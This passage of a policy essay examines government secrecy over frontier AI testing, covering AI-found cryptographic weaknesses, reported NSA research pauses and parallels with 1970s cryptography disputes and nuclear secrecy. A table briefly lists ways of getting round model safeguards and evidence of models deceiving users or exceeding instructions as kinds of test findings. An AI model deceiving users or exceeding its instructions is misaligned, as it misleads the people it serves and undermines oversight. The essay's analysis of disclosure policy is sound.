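The legal ground for withholding each record matters when judging the information claim. Besides classified information, the act exempts trade secrets, confidential business information and officials' internal advice. The exemption for classified information would cover the benchmarks, but the framework is not classified, so any lawful refusal to release it would need another exemption. A power company or a railway ministry might use these other exemptions in a dispute unrelated to national security.

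The lawsuit also shows that outsiders can act much earlier when they know a secret exists. Trump had announced the classified tests in a public order, so Protect Democracy, unlike Hanford's neighbours, knew what to request. It sued within three months of his signing the order but has not yet obtained the documents.

### The pause in cryptography research

The clearest example of a hazard that companies and officials kept secret involves encryption, which protects banking, messages and much else online by scrambling data. Much encryption relies on mathematical problems that are easy to create but very hard to solve, such as finding which two large prime numbers were multiplied to produce a given number. Someone who finds a faster way to solve such a problem may be able to read other people's data or forge their digital signatures.

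On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always been there. They did not consider them an immediate threat. The weaknesses did not affect newer "post-quantum" standards, which government scientists had chosen for their resistance to future quantum computers.

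The companies had reported the findings to the government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Summer | Companies and officials were discussing the problem privately, according to VandeHei |
| October | Anthropic put its AI cryptography research on hold, according to a source quoted by Reuters |
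| November | Google's research came almost to a stop, according to two sources quoted by Reuters |
| 2 December | The NSA publicly advised an immediate move to post-quantum cryptography |
| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that they had found weaknesses |
| 8 December | The NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause |

VandeHei reported that the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. He was unsure whether every company had agreed. A Reuters story, published by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cited two unnamed sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused research at the NSA's request.

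The same sources described rules the NSA was considering. People in the AI industry would need government security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, the NSA would get a first look at any significant finding, and companies would limit their customers' ability to search for weaknesses. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

*NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reported the agency's denial. This does not settle the matter, because an agency can ask for a pause in one kind of research without slowing AI in general. Altman's remarks fit the reports better. He said on a podcast that the government had rightly decided that it should determine "who sees what when" in work of this kind. The joint statement, which his company signed, was less supportive, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate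 research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

The disclosure delay is hard to measure because the companies are keeping the discovery dates secret. If they found the first weaknesses by the summer, the delay was probably between two and six months, much shorter than the seven years and nine months at Shika. It could still have done harm, since a spy who recorded encrypted messages during those months could read them later if an attack became practical. An earlier warning would have helped somewhat, though replacing cryptography is slow. Anthropic and OpenAI, which knew about the problem first, do not expect to finish replacing it in their own systems until the first half of 2027.

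Officials also had to consider how the public would react. Bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell sharply after the December announcement. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how the government and the companies then coordinated statements to calm people after a week of conflicting warnings. As with Hanford's river data, security and a wish to avoid alarm were both reasons to say little.

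### The NSA and the cryptographers of the 1970s

The NSA had tried to restrict private cryptography before. In the 1970s, academics began publishing serious research in a field that governments had almost monopolised. The House Committee on Government Operations described the resulting dispute in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), a report on government attempts to classify ideas that private citizens had developed.

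In 1977 an NSA employee, Joseph Meyer, wrote to a professional engineering society to warn that presenting papers on cryptography might break arms export rules. The agency said he had written on his own initiative. In 1978 the government imposed secrecy orders on two inventions: an encryption device by George Davida, a Wisconsin professor, and a voice scrambler by a group in Seattle. A 1951 law allowed such orders on patent applications, even when the inventor had used no government money or information. The government withdrew both orders within months, after protests.

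In 1978, Justice Department lawyers concluded that using the arms export rules to stop private scientists from publishing cryptographic ideas was unconstitutional. The NSA later turned to a voluntary system in which researchers could send it papers for review before publication.

The 2026 dispute closely resembles the earlier one. In both, people outside the government had made the discoveries, and officials had no legal category like Restricted Data that made the knowledge secret from the start. They relied on requests, the threat of other laws, and the cooperation of people who didn't want a fight. A rule letting the NSA see findings first would probably revive the constitutional argument, at least if it delayed publication.

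The differences mostly make secrecy easier now. A professor in 1977 needed little more than a journal and a university salary. A modern AI company needs the government's goodwill to release products, sell them abroad and win contracts, so it is more likely to comply with an informal request. Only a few companies have models strong enough for this work. What the companies found is also more dangerous, because it weakens protections already in use, while many of the academics were designing new ones. But cryptographers trust a cipher only after many people have tried and failed to break it, so making good ciphers requires research on attacks.

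The US government's record on controlling cryptography gives reason to doubt the new proposals. Public cryptography survived the disputes of the 1970s and became the basis of internet security. In the 1990s the government again tried to control the use and export of strong encryption, and failed. According to Reuters, the clearance requirement would be the tightest American restriction on cryptographic technology since the 1990s.

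### What officials could publish

ACHRE's distinction between the fact, the purpose and the means of a risk fits this case well. On 2 December the NSA disclosed the fact of the risk, that important cryptography was weaker than people had believed, and advised them to replace it. The companies kept the means, their methods of attack, secret, but people could protect themselves without knowing the mathematics.

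The distinction is less clear than it was for the bomb tests, because just knowing that a weakness exists can help attackers. It lets rival researchers look for the flaw with more confidence. The government could still justify a warning, since far more people need to replace their encryption than are able to find the flaw, but it had a better reason for some delay than officials at Hanford had in the 1950s.

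For the testing of models in general, the same reasoning suggests roughly the following division.

| Information from a test | How it could help an attacker | Could officials publish it? |
|---|---|---|
| Working attacks on software or encryption | Directly | Only after people have fixed or replaced what is vulnerable |
| Ways of getting round a model's safeguards | Directly | A general description, with details after a repair |
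| The exact test tasks and pass marks | They would reveal what the government can detect, and developers could train models to the test | Probably not |
| The kinds of ability that lead to closer review | Very little | Yes |
| How many models officials delayed or rejected, and broadly why | A little, if it identifies a model worth stealing | Yes, perhaps after the company has secured the model |
| Evidence that a model deceives its users or exceeds its instructions | Usually little | Yes, without any technique for provoking the behaviour |

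Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* takes a similar position, accepting that the government should classify some technical detail but calling for it to publish the categories of capability that trigger a review, the standard of evidence, and the process by which the NSA's director decides. Congress could also receive information too sensitive for the public. One bill, the AI Incident Reporting Act, would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders after it received a report of a serious incident.

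The findings in the last row of the table may matter most to ordinary users. They lie outside the order's classified tests of cyber capabilities, but a separate decision may have affected them. In June the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian testing unit in the Commerce Department. A letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) cited reports that officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the administration to let CAISI publish as much as possible. He said its public reports on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid them.

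That month, Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos broke into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. Defense One (2026) reported that the remark set off widespread speculation online. An unnamed official then told a journalist that Warner had misunderstood, and that Mythos had been used in a deliberate test of the security of internal networks. With only fragments of the results public, people without clearances could not tell which account was right. A short unclassified summary could have described the scope of the exercise without revealing which defences had failed.

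### The case for secrecy

Theft is the strongest reason to keep this work secret. AI companies are responsible for their own security, and a copied file can reveal their methods to a foreign government. Some estimates in the Reuters story put Chinese models only about 90 days behind American ones, so a competitor might be able to use a stolen technique almost immediately. Criminals could also use a published attack that they could not have discovered themselves.

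Early access gives officials time to prepare. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, says in Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026) that it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies to go without it. A promise of confidentiality may also persuade companies to show the government models and faults that they would otherwise hide from competitors. Under the order, a new clearinghouse is supposed to check software flaws and coordinate the distribution of repairs. If it works, the engineers who need to know about a flaw found in classified testing could learn of it before an attacker does.

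Secret work can also be managed well internally, as Rickover's system of reports in the naval reactor programme suggests. The NSA has far more experience with codes than any civilian agency. VandeHei considers it the only federal body with the skill and staff to test the strongest models and handle an encryption crisis.

In a Semafor column, the journalist Reed offers a more relaxed defence. He compares AI with the early aeroplanes of the 1920s and suspects that the government has not yet developed much of a testing system to hide. That may have been true in August, when he was writing about the unpublished framework, but it is harder to believe after the reports of rejected models and paused research.

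### The case against secrecy

Reed also argues against secret testing. Nobody uses secret methods to approve medicines or test the safety of cars, and people would have little confidence in the results if anyone did. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) likewise calls for verifiable evidence about AI instead of "institutional faith". The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* proposes giving CAISI the lead role in evaluation, which the order gives to intelligence and cyber-defence agencies. That would not guarantee publication, as the reported order to CAISI shows, but a civilian standards body has less reason to treat every result as an intelligence secret.

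Secrecy may also fail to protect anything. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not, since "there is no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Two companies found weaknesses separately within a few months, which supports his view, and a third laboratory abroad might do the same. Anthropic had lost nearly two months to the pause, according to one of Reuters' sources. In *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions*, Geller (2026) reports that industry representatives and independent experts similarly objected that controls on research would damage national security.

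Clearances would also divide the people doing the work. American AI companies employ foreign experts around the world, and the government might classify some of these experts' discoveries and bar them from reading their own work. This compartmentalisation could hide a danger from the person best able to understand it. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting so many sensitive details in government systems also creates a new target for spies.

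Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, made a broader argument in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) about companies that might develop AI with human-level general abilities and keep it from the public. He argued that secrecy would leave a small group of insiders, working under great pressure, to judge whether they could control such a system, while most of the scientists who might notice their mistakes knew nothing about it. He also argued that it would give those insiders a dangerous amount of power. His argument applies less strongly to a 30-day preview of a product that a company is about to sell than to the models reportedly rejected, which outside researchers may never get to examine.

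In *The Double Black Box* (2025), the law professor Ashley Deeks argues that AI makes national security decisions harder to oversee because it puts one opaque system inside another. Even experts often can't explain why a model produced a particular answer, and secrecy keeps Congress, courts and the public from seeing how officials used it. Deeks writes mainly about the government's own use of AI, but the problem extends to testing. If a classified test gives a misleading result, the error may come from the model, the test or the official who interpreted it, and few people can find out which.

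The companies would still be secretive if the testing were not classified. In October, for example, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute over company confidentiality. Companies also have commercial reasons to hide faults, as Hokuriku did. A government that sees the faults early could force a company to correct them, but the benefit depends on whether anyone outside the arrangement can check that the government did so.

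### How far the nuclear comparison goes

AI differs from nuclear technology in ways that limit what can be predicted from Hanford or Mayak. Making a plutonium bomb requires reactors, chemical plants and scarce material, all of which inspectors can look for, while an AI model is software that a thief can copy. Governments created the nuclear industry and could decide from the start who could know about it. Frontier AI developed in private companies, with published research and customers in many countries, before officials tried to classify parts of it.

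Secrecy can hide a dangerous ability in an unreleased model more completely than it could hide the iodine released at Hanford, because the ability leaves no trace outside the company's computers. After the model is released, the ability is harder to hide than a production reactor's hazards were, because millions of people can use the model and independent researchers can test it without the government's permission, which nobody could do with a reactor.

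Mathematical discoveries are perhaps the least like the nuclear case. The Soviet Union could not work out Hanford's plutonium output from physics alone, but a weakness in a cipher is the same everywhere, so anyone with enough skill or computing power can find it without stealing anything. Keeping such a weakness secret can therefore allow time for repairs, but the secrecy becomes less valuable as other laboratories catch up, and people who still rely on the old cipher remain exposed.
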